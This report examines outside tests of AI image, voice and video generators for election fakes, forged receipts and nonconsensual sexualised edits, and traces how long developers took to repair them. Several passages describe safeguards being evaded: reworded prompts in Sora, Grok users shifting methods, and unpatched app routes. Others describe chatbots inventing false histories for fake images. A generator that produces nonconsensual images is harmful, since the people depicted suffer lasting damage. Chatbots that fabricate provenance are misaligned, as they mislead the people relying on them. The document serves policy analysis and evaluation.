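In October 2026, the Brennan Center repeated its image tests on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, report that only one company had made real safety improvements. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) adds that two others had made convincing fakes easier to create and the rest had changed little.

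| Generator | First tests | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Consistently drew cartoons, and the slower version refused the memo |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | More realistic images with no visible watermark, but an invisible one remained |
| Meta AI | Refused to draw a fake executive order on mail voting | Drew the order, with some garbled text |

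Meta AI's forged executive order shows that poor spelling still gave some protection in late 2026 when the generator failed to refuse. It also shows why developers should repeat old tests, because Meta AI refused the request in April but complied in October. However, a single prompt is weak evidence that Meta had changed anything. A generator that randomly refuses a request half the time has a one in four chance of refusing in April and complying in October with no change to its safeguards. Several attempts per prompt would have made the comparison more convincing.

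OpenAI's cartoons are a useful compromise between refusing and complying. A cartoon of a memo can still illustrate an article or a joke, but nobody is likely to mistake it for a government record. A cartoon wouldn't help people who need realistic props.

### Why another test found that ChatGPT complied

A few days after the retest appeared, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) found that OpenAI's new generator made images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases, which seems to contradict the retest.

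Both results can be true because the two teams asked for different things. The Brennan Center's examples concerned ballots, voter rolls and government orders, while NewsGuard's concerned candidates. A company can tighten its rules on election procedures while leaving its rules on candidates fairly loose.

OpenAI loosened its rules on images of political candidates. Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* quotes the company's January 2024 promise that DALL·E would decline requests for real people, "including candidates". OpenAI dropped that rule for adults when it released 4o image generation. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself* describes a test in which researchers asked the new generator to draw fifteen well-known people at a protest. It drew about half of them, including Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York.

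In an earlier NewsGuard test, DALL·E produced false or misleading news images for only two of 20 prompts, while Grok did so for 16. With so few prompts, DALL·E's true rate could have been as high as 30 percent, still far below 80 percent. The earlier test used different prompts, so the increase since then is only a rough guide to the effect of the new policy.

The two groups may also have scored images differently. The Brennan Center gave ChatGPT credit for replacing realistic pictures with cartoons. If NewsGuard counted any image that conveyed the false claim as a failure, a cartoon could have failed its test. The teams may also have tested different versions of the generator.

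Running both sets of prompts on the same version with the same scoring would settle most of this. The test should include documents that fall under both subjects, such as a forged letter in which a candidate admits to tampering with ballots, because neither published result predicts how ChatGPT would respond to that request.

These tests also measure only what the generators will produce. As EconoTimes notes, they don't show how many voters saw such images or whether anyone voted differently. A separate NewsGuard tracker counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms by October 26 but did not establish that all the claims came from AI.

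### Labels that travel with the picture

When a generator doesn't refuse, the remaining protection is provenance data. The three kinds of label differ mainly in where they sit.

| Label | Where it sits | Does it survive a screenshot? | Who can read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | On the picture | Yes, if the screenshot includes it | Anyone |
| C2PA metadata | In the file, beside the picture | No | Software that looks for it |
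| SynthID | In the pixels | It should | A compatible detector |

C2PA metadata is a signed record of which tool made an image. It is attached to the image file, and a screenshot creates a new file with the same picture but without the record. People often take screenshots for innocent reasons, so missing metadata is only weak evidence that a receipt is forged.

SynthID is a watermark made of small pixel changes that people can't see but a detector can recognise. A screenshot copies the pixels, so it normally copies the watermark too. Novak (2026) reports in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* that the watermark survives cropping and general photo editing. In 2025, OpenAI mentioned only metadata in its public answer about fake receipts. The company later added SynthID, which gives employers a better chance of catching newer fakes.

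Google opened its detector to the public at SynthID.com on October 7, 2026. It recognises images only from tools made by Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, so an image from any other generator can pass. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 receipts, of which 20 are fake, and ten of the fakes carry a watermark the detector can read. If it catches all ten, the other 990 receipts still include ten fakes. A clean result therefore only lowers the chance that a receipt is fake from 2 percent to about 1 percent.

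Even a detected watermark can lead to a wrong conclusion. Novak asked Gemini about a generated picture of two politicians with Grimace, a McDonald's character. Gemini answered that Grimace had been added to a real photograph, although the whole picture was fake. A similar mistake could persuade an accountant that only one line of a wholly forged invoice was false.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on August 2, 2026, requires companies to put provenance data in the images their tools generate and to offer free public detection tools. It does not require the data to be readable by other companies' tools, so Gemini can label its images in a way that ChatGPT doesn't recognise. Norden argued for a common standard or for detectors that work across companies.

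Many people will ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. The Brennan Center showed chatbots the fakes it had made, and most failed to recognise them, even those they had generated themselves. Some invented a history for the picture, such as a real event or a named photographer. When the researchers tried again after the California law took effect, Ahmed (2026) found in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots did not look for the required labels.

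Gemini was an exception. It began to read the metadata, which improved its results, and explained what the metadata could and could not establish. This suggests the other companies could improve their chatbots without inventing a new detector, at least for images that still carry a label.

People also do badly, both by accepting fakes and by rejecting real documents. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, found that participants wrongly called real receipts and lists synthetic in 51.3 percent of cases. They pointed to creases, warped paper and uneven alignment, which are normal in a photographed receipt. An employer who tells staff to look harder may therefore accuse honest employees.

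Checking an expense claim against a card payment works however realistic the receipt looks, because the payment record comes from a bank. The method doesn't work for cash, and a receipt that matches a payment can still give false details of the purchase. AppZen flagged 1,471 fakes by other means, so PYMNTS exaggerates when it calls payment matching the only defence left. Several of the people PYMNTS quotes sell payment software.

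Readers can check an identity card in a similar way if its issuer offers a check, as India does for Aadhaar. Official letters are harder to verify. A reader can look for a memo on the agency's website, but not finding it there proves little. When the Brennan Center checked the sources that chatbots cited about elections, many of the broken links were to government pages, and Norden said the administration had taken a lot of them down.

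## How long repairs have taken

Update lag is the time between a capability's release and the first evidence that a safeguard covers it. The evidence has to come from a test, because a company can announce a repair that doesn't work. OpenAI published a biological-risk policy for images 392 days after it released 4o image generation. Judging whether that is slow requires comparable dates for other capabilities.

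### Six dates to record

1. **First warning:** someone publishes a document that connects the capability with the harm.
2. **Release:** the public can use the capability.
3. **First documented harm:** someone reports real misuse, or an outside test fails.
4. **Announced repair:** the developer says what it has changed.
5. **Independent check:** someone outside the company tests the repair.
6. **Binding law:** a rule aimed at this kind of output begins to apply.

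The time from warning to release is how long the developer had to prepare. The time from documented harm to announced repair measures how fast the developer reacted. Update lag is the time from release until the safeguard passes an independent check.

If no safeguard has passed yet, the lag is still running and only its minimum length is known. Leaving unfinished lags out of an average makes repairs look faster than they are, just as a hospital would underestimate how long patients survive if it counted only those who had died.

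### Voice cloning at ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs sells synthetic speech, including copies of a person's voice made from a short recording. People knew such copies were dangerous well before the company launched. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that criminals had used a synthetic voice to trick a British energy company out of about €220,000, and the US Federal Trade Commission held a workshop on voice cloning in January 2020.

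ElevenLabs opened its service to the public on January 23, 2023. Within a week, users of the forum 4chan had used it to fake recordings of celebrities reading racist and violent text. Vice reported on the recordings on January 30, and ElevenLabs acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases the same day. On January 31 it limited voice cloning to paying customers, saying that free, anonymous accounts had produced almost all the malicious recordings. It also promised a tool for recognising audio made with its service, and released it that June.

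That response came quickly, eight days after launch, but both measures help trace an abuser afterwards and neither checks whether the speaker has agreed. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The security company Pindrop traced the audio to ElevenLabs, which suspended the account responsible. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning services in March 2025. On four of them, including ElevenLabs, it could copy a voice from public recordings by doing little more than ticking a box to confirm it had permission.

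Regulators acted quickly after the calls went out. On February 8, 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on artificial voices in automated calls covered AI-generated voices. The ruling applies to callers but not to the makers of the voices.

### Characters and likenesses in Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own sharing app, on September 30, 2025. It had reason to expect a dispute over famous characters, since Disney and Universal had sued the image company Midjourney over theirs in June. The Wall Street Journal reported the day before the launch that Sora would use copyrighted material unless the owners opted out. Sora required permission to depict living people, but not historical figures.

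The characters therefore appeared because OpenAI chose to allow them, not because of a coverage gap, and it reversed that choice almost at once. By October 1, users were sharing videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu. On October 3, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised copyright owners finer control, closer to the permission rule for living people.

Repairs involving people's likenesses took longer. On October 16, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful ones. On October 20, OpenAI, the actor Bryan Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA jointly announced stronger protection after Sora had reproduced Cranston without his consent. OpenAI already had a rule against reproducing people without their consent, so the Cranston videos were a filter error.

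That autumn, the news site 404 Media reported that reworded prompts could still produce recognisable characters. By then the system was refusing many direct requests, so the repair had some effect, but nobody published figures showing how much.

### Sexualised edits by Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into his social network X. In August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" setting that could produce nudity. Ten days later, 15 consumer and child-safety groups wrote to US authorities. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), noted that the setting was not available for real photographs users uploaded. It warned that xAI could remove this limit at any moment, which "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

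On December 24, Musk announced that X users could edit pictures with Grok, including ones other people had posted. *Live Coverage* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) dates the surge in requests to undress women and girls to December 28–31. Some users had obtained such images a few days before the announcement, so the release date is slightly uncertain. The researcher Genevieve Oh estimated that Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour between January 5 and 6.

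Governments reacted within days. On January 2, India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report the actions it had taken. Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, contacted X on January 5 and demanded an explanation by January 9. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, called the images "absolutely appalling" (Fortune, 2026).

Musk first responded substantively on January 3, saying that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. xAI first changed the product on January 9, when it limited image generation on X to subscribers. The separate Grok app remained free, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Like ElevenLabs three years earlier, xAI began by limiting who could use the tool, without changing what it could generate.

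Grok's output changed on January 14, when X announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers. X also promised to block such images where they are illegal.

### What outside tests of Grok found

By January 15, journalists at Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge had found that the Grok app and website still produced nude images of real people. The repair covered only one route to the generator, and testing every route would have exposed the gap.

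Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another wearing clothes and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests on January 14–16 and 29 of 43 on January 27–28. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests.

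The fall from 82 to 67 percent is weak evidence of progress. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed, and xAI did not answer questions about whether it had altered anything. The reporters found that Grok's public account had stopped producing the earlier flood of images, so the repair had worked better there than in private use.

*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a January analysis that found nudity or sexual activity in most of the Grok content examined. This finding is weaker evidence about the repair, because xAI permitted some adult content and a count of nudity does not show who had consented.

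In April, NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real women posted on X over the previous month, far fewer than in January. None of the women was naked or appeared to be a minor. Grok refused or ignored many public requests, but NBC could not see what people were making privately.

The answer to "how long did xAI take?" therefore ranges from about two weeks to never.

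| Measured from | Measured to | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Release, December 24, 2025 | Subscribers only, January 9, 2026 | 16 |
| Release | Wider block, January 14 | 21 |
| Surge of misuse, December 28 | Wider block | 17 |
| Warning letter, August 14, 2025 | Wider block | 153 |
| Release | EU ban applies, December 2, 2026 | 343 |
| Release | An outside test that the repair passed | Unfinished |

A company would tend to quote the 17-day figure, which is counted from when the problem became obvious, but someone whose photograph Grok altered in February would care more about the last row.

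### The European ban

The outcry over Grok also led to an EU ban on "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers added the ban to a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act that the European Commission had proposed on November 19, 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The package was mainly about simplifying the Act and postponing some of its duties. Negotiators agreed on May 7, 2026, and the law entered into force on July 27. The ban took effect on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

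Lawmakers happened to have a suitable bill already under negotiation, and a new proposal would probably have taken longer. Even so, 209 of the 343 days between Grok's release and the ban passed after the negotiators had agreed.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, who helped steer the bill through, calling it an "outright ban". For general-purpose tools the wording is more conditional. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company may not put a system on the market if making these images is its intended purpose. For any other system, the ban applies only if both of these conditions hold:

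- The system's design or features make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them reliably and "to correct observed or reported misuse".

A company can therefore break the rule by failing to anticipate a harm, as well as by failing to respond to one. A warning like the August 2025 letter would help show that the outcome was foreseeable, and a test like Reuters' would help show that it was reproducible. The law sets no deadline for a correction, so regulators and courts will have to decide how much delay is reasonable.

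The ban also doesn't cover every kind of image involved in the scandal. For adults, it covers only realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Reuters didn't ask for nudity or sex acts, and a picture of a colleague in a bikini may fall outside the definition, so a developer could comply with the law and still fail the Reuters test.

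Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification tools has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon of December 2. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. One day is too short to judge the ban, and the maximum fine of €35 million or 7 percent of global turnover may yet have an effect. But The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned a week earlier that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

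Some laws already applied before December 2. According to the August 2025 letter, 38 US states had laws against AI-generated intimate images made without consent, and in March 2026 a Dutch court ordered that Grok stop producing undressed images of people. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce those it has. The British case supports enforcing existing rules. Ofcom opened its investigation on January 12, partly to establish whether X had updated its risk assessment before changing the service, as British law already required. Nine months later, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), the investigation had entered a new phase, but Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law.

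### Six cases side by side

The table adds the three text-rendering cases. A dash marks a step with no known date.

| Case | First warning | Release | First harm or failed test | Announced repair | Independent check | Binding law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs: cloned voices | 2019 | January 23, 2023 | January 30, 2023 | January 31, 2023 | March 2025: failed | February 8, 2024, for automated calls |
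| Sora 2: characters and likenesses | June 2025 | September 30, 2025 | October 1, 2025 | October 3, 2025, for characters; October 16 and 20 for likenesses | Autumn 2025: partly failed | Copyright law already applied |
| Grok: sexualised edits | August 14, 2025 | December 24, 2025 | December 28, 2025 | January 9 and 14, 2026 | January 2026: failed; April 2026: better, still failing | December 2, 2026, in the EU |
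| Offensive words in images | 2024, for hateful combinations | April 2023 | February 2025 | February 2025, by researchers | – | – |
| Dangerous instructions in images | October 2023 | March 25, 2025 | April 2026, in OpenAI's own review | April 21, 2026 | – | – |
| Forged documents | October 2023 | March 25, 2025 | March 29, 2025 | None for receipts | October 2026: ChatGPT better on election documents | August 2, 2026, for labels in California |

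Some entries in the table are judgement calls. Offensive words have no single release date, so the table uses DeepFloyd IF's. The repair in that row is the one tested on ToxicBench, though no developer is known to have adopted that repair. The count for dangerous instructions could instead start with Images 2.0, whose pictures worried OpenAI's expert. OpenAI announced that model and its new policy together, so the wait for a repair would then be zero days instead of 392.

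No row in the table contains a clean pass. The closest is the Brennan Center's retest of ChatGPT, which covered election documents but not receipts or identity cards. By the strict definition, none of the six update lags has ended.

### What seems to speed a repair

The three cases that became international scandals had the shortest waits, with a first repair announced 3, 8 and 16 days after release. But publicity did not always lead to a repair. Fake receipts were in the news within a week of 4o image generation's launch, yet OpenAI had announced no repair for them by early December 2026, 620 days after the launch. Dangerous instructions caused no scandal, but OpenAI made a repair because it had gone looking for the problem.

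Complaints from named victims seem to help get repairs made, but the repairs can still be incomplete. OpenAI acted on King and Cranston after King's estate, Cranston and a union complained. Two weeks earlier, it had acted on cartoon characters, where the injured parties were film studios already suing another company. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, said publicly on January 5 that Grok users were targeting her, and sued xAI ten days later. Yet IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a later Grok video that showed her dancing in a bikini.

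Legal pressure best fits the timing of X's changes. X limited image generation to subscribers on the day of Ofcom's deadline, and announced the wider block two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. But India's 72-hour order expired without any change to the product. Malaysia and Indonesia also cut off access on January 11, and newspapers were covering the story daily, so outsiders can't tell which pressure mattered. Internal messages from that fortnight could settle the question, if a court or regulator ever publishes them.

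The two harms that are spread thinly over many victims, forged documents and offensive words, have gone longest without a repair by a developer. If the order of the six cases were random, those two would come last one time in 15. This is suggestive at best, particularly since the pattern was noticed only after the dates were lined up.

Fixes for forgery may instead have taken longer because harmful requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones, not because the victims are scattered. Few people have a good reason to undress a stranger in a photograph, but many have a good reason to make a receipt, so a filter for forgeries blocks more honest users. Indian identity cards could help to test which explanation is right, because the victims of those forgeries are also scattered but realistic copies have few legitimate uses. If ChatGPT now refuses to make the cards and still makes receipts, the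 difficulty of telling requests apart is probably the better explanation.

We can't conclude much more than this from six cases. Three of them come from OpenAI, and two of those began with the same launch. The ElevenLabs, Sora and Grok cases were chosen because they made headlines, so scandal and quick announcements are bound to appear together. The sample leaves out gaps that developers quietly closed before anyone noticed, and harms that nobody has yet traced to an image generator. To get a fairer sample, researchers would need to take every major release over several years, whether or not anything went wrong, and look for all six dates.

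### The argument for releasing and correcting in use

OpenAI made a version of this argument in March 2025, when it said that real use would help it to find the right balance. Spelled out, the general argument has three premises:

1. Developers can't predict most harms before people use a product.
2. The harms that appear early are small.
3. Once a developer sees a harm, it can repair the product quickly.

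If all three hold, a developer learns more from a release than from further months of testing, and the release does the public little harm.

Most of the cases in the table count against the first premise. In five of the six, somebody had published a warning before the release, and the letter about Grok identified the change that later caused the damage. Hindsight makes these warnings look more impressive, because people who look for a warning after a scandal will usually find one, and nobody counts the warnings that came to nothing. The premise is stronger when applied to the details of how people misuse a system. NBC found that Grok's users kept changing their methods after January to get around the new restrictions, and it would have been hard to list those methods in advance. So xAI did not need a release to learn that people would try to undress strangers in images, but a developer can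 learn from a release how people will evade a safeguard.

The size of early harms depends on how many people can use the product and where its output goes. The sums in AppZen's sample of fake receipts were modest. Grok published its images directly to a social network, and the harm was large even on the lower hourly estimate. At Oh's rate, each day of delay meant about 160,000 more images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, while Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors.

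A developer can make the second premise truer by starting with a small group of users and keeping the output private. An invitation system may not be enough to keep the group small. Sora 2 had one, and OpenAI reported more than a million downloads in the first five days.

Repairs look fast only if they are counted as finished when the company announces them. ElevenLabs, OpenAI and xAI each announced a repair within 16 days, and in each case outsiders later got around it or found that it was incomplete. In the Dutch case, xAI argued that it could not prevent all abuse and should not be penalized for the acts of malicious users. Perhaps no image generator can prevent all abuse, but a company that makes this argument can't also use quick repair to justify releasing early. For a downloadable model, the third premise fails because a repair doesn't change the copies people already have.

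The argument also depends on the developer seeing the harm, though its supporters tend not to state this. Grok's images appeared in public under Grok's own name, but forged receipts cause harm where the developer can't see it. A company could therefore wait years for evidence from use and receive almost none.

Withholding a capability also has drawbacks, which its critics rightly say are easy to overlook. In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress whose illness had impaired her speech, addressed the House of Representatives in a copy of her own voice made with ElevenLabs. She could not have done so if voice cloning had been banned until someone built a perfect consent check. Millions of people use readable text in images for menus, lessons and signs, and a year's delay would have made all of them wait in order to prevent some expense fraud.

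A developer can often hold back one function instead of the whole product. xAI could have released picture editing and blocked requests to undress strangers, as its rivals did. Honest users would have lost little, perhaps the ability to try swimwear on their own photographs. Delaying the editing tool by two weeks for more testing might have prevented most of January's images. A broad block on generating receipts is harder to justify, because it would stop many honest users and the known losses from fake receipts are small.

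Releasing a system and correcting it later is therefore easiest to defend when the possible harms are small, visible to the developer and reversible. A tasteless cartoon usually meets those conditions. The harm from sexual images of a real person can't be undone, since others may have saved copies before the developer acts, and neither can the harm from accurate instructions for a biological weapon.
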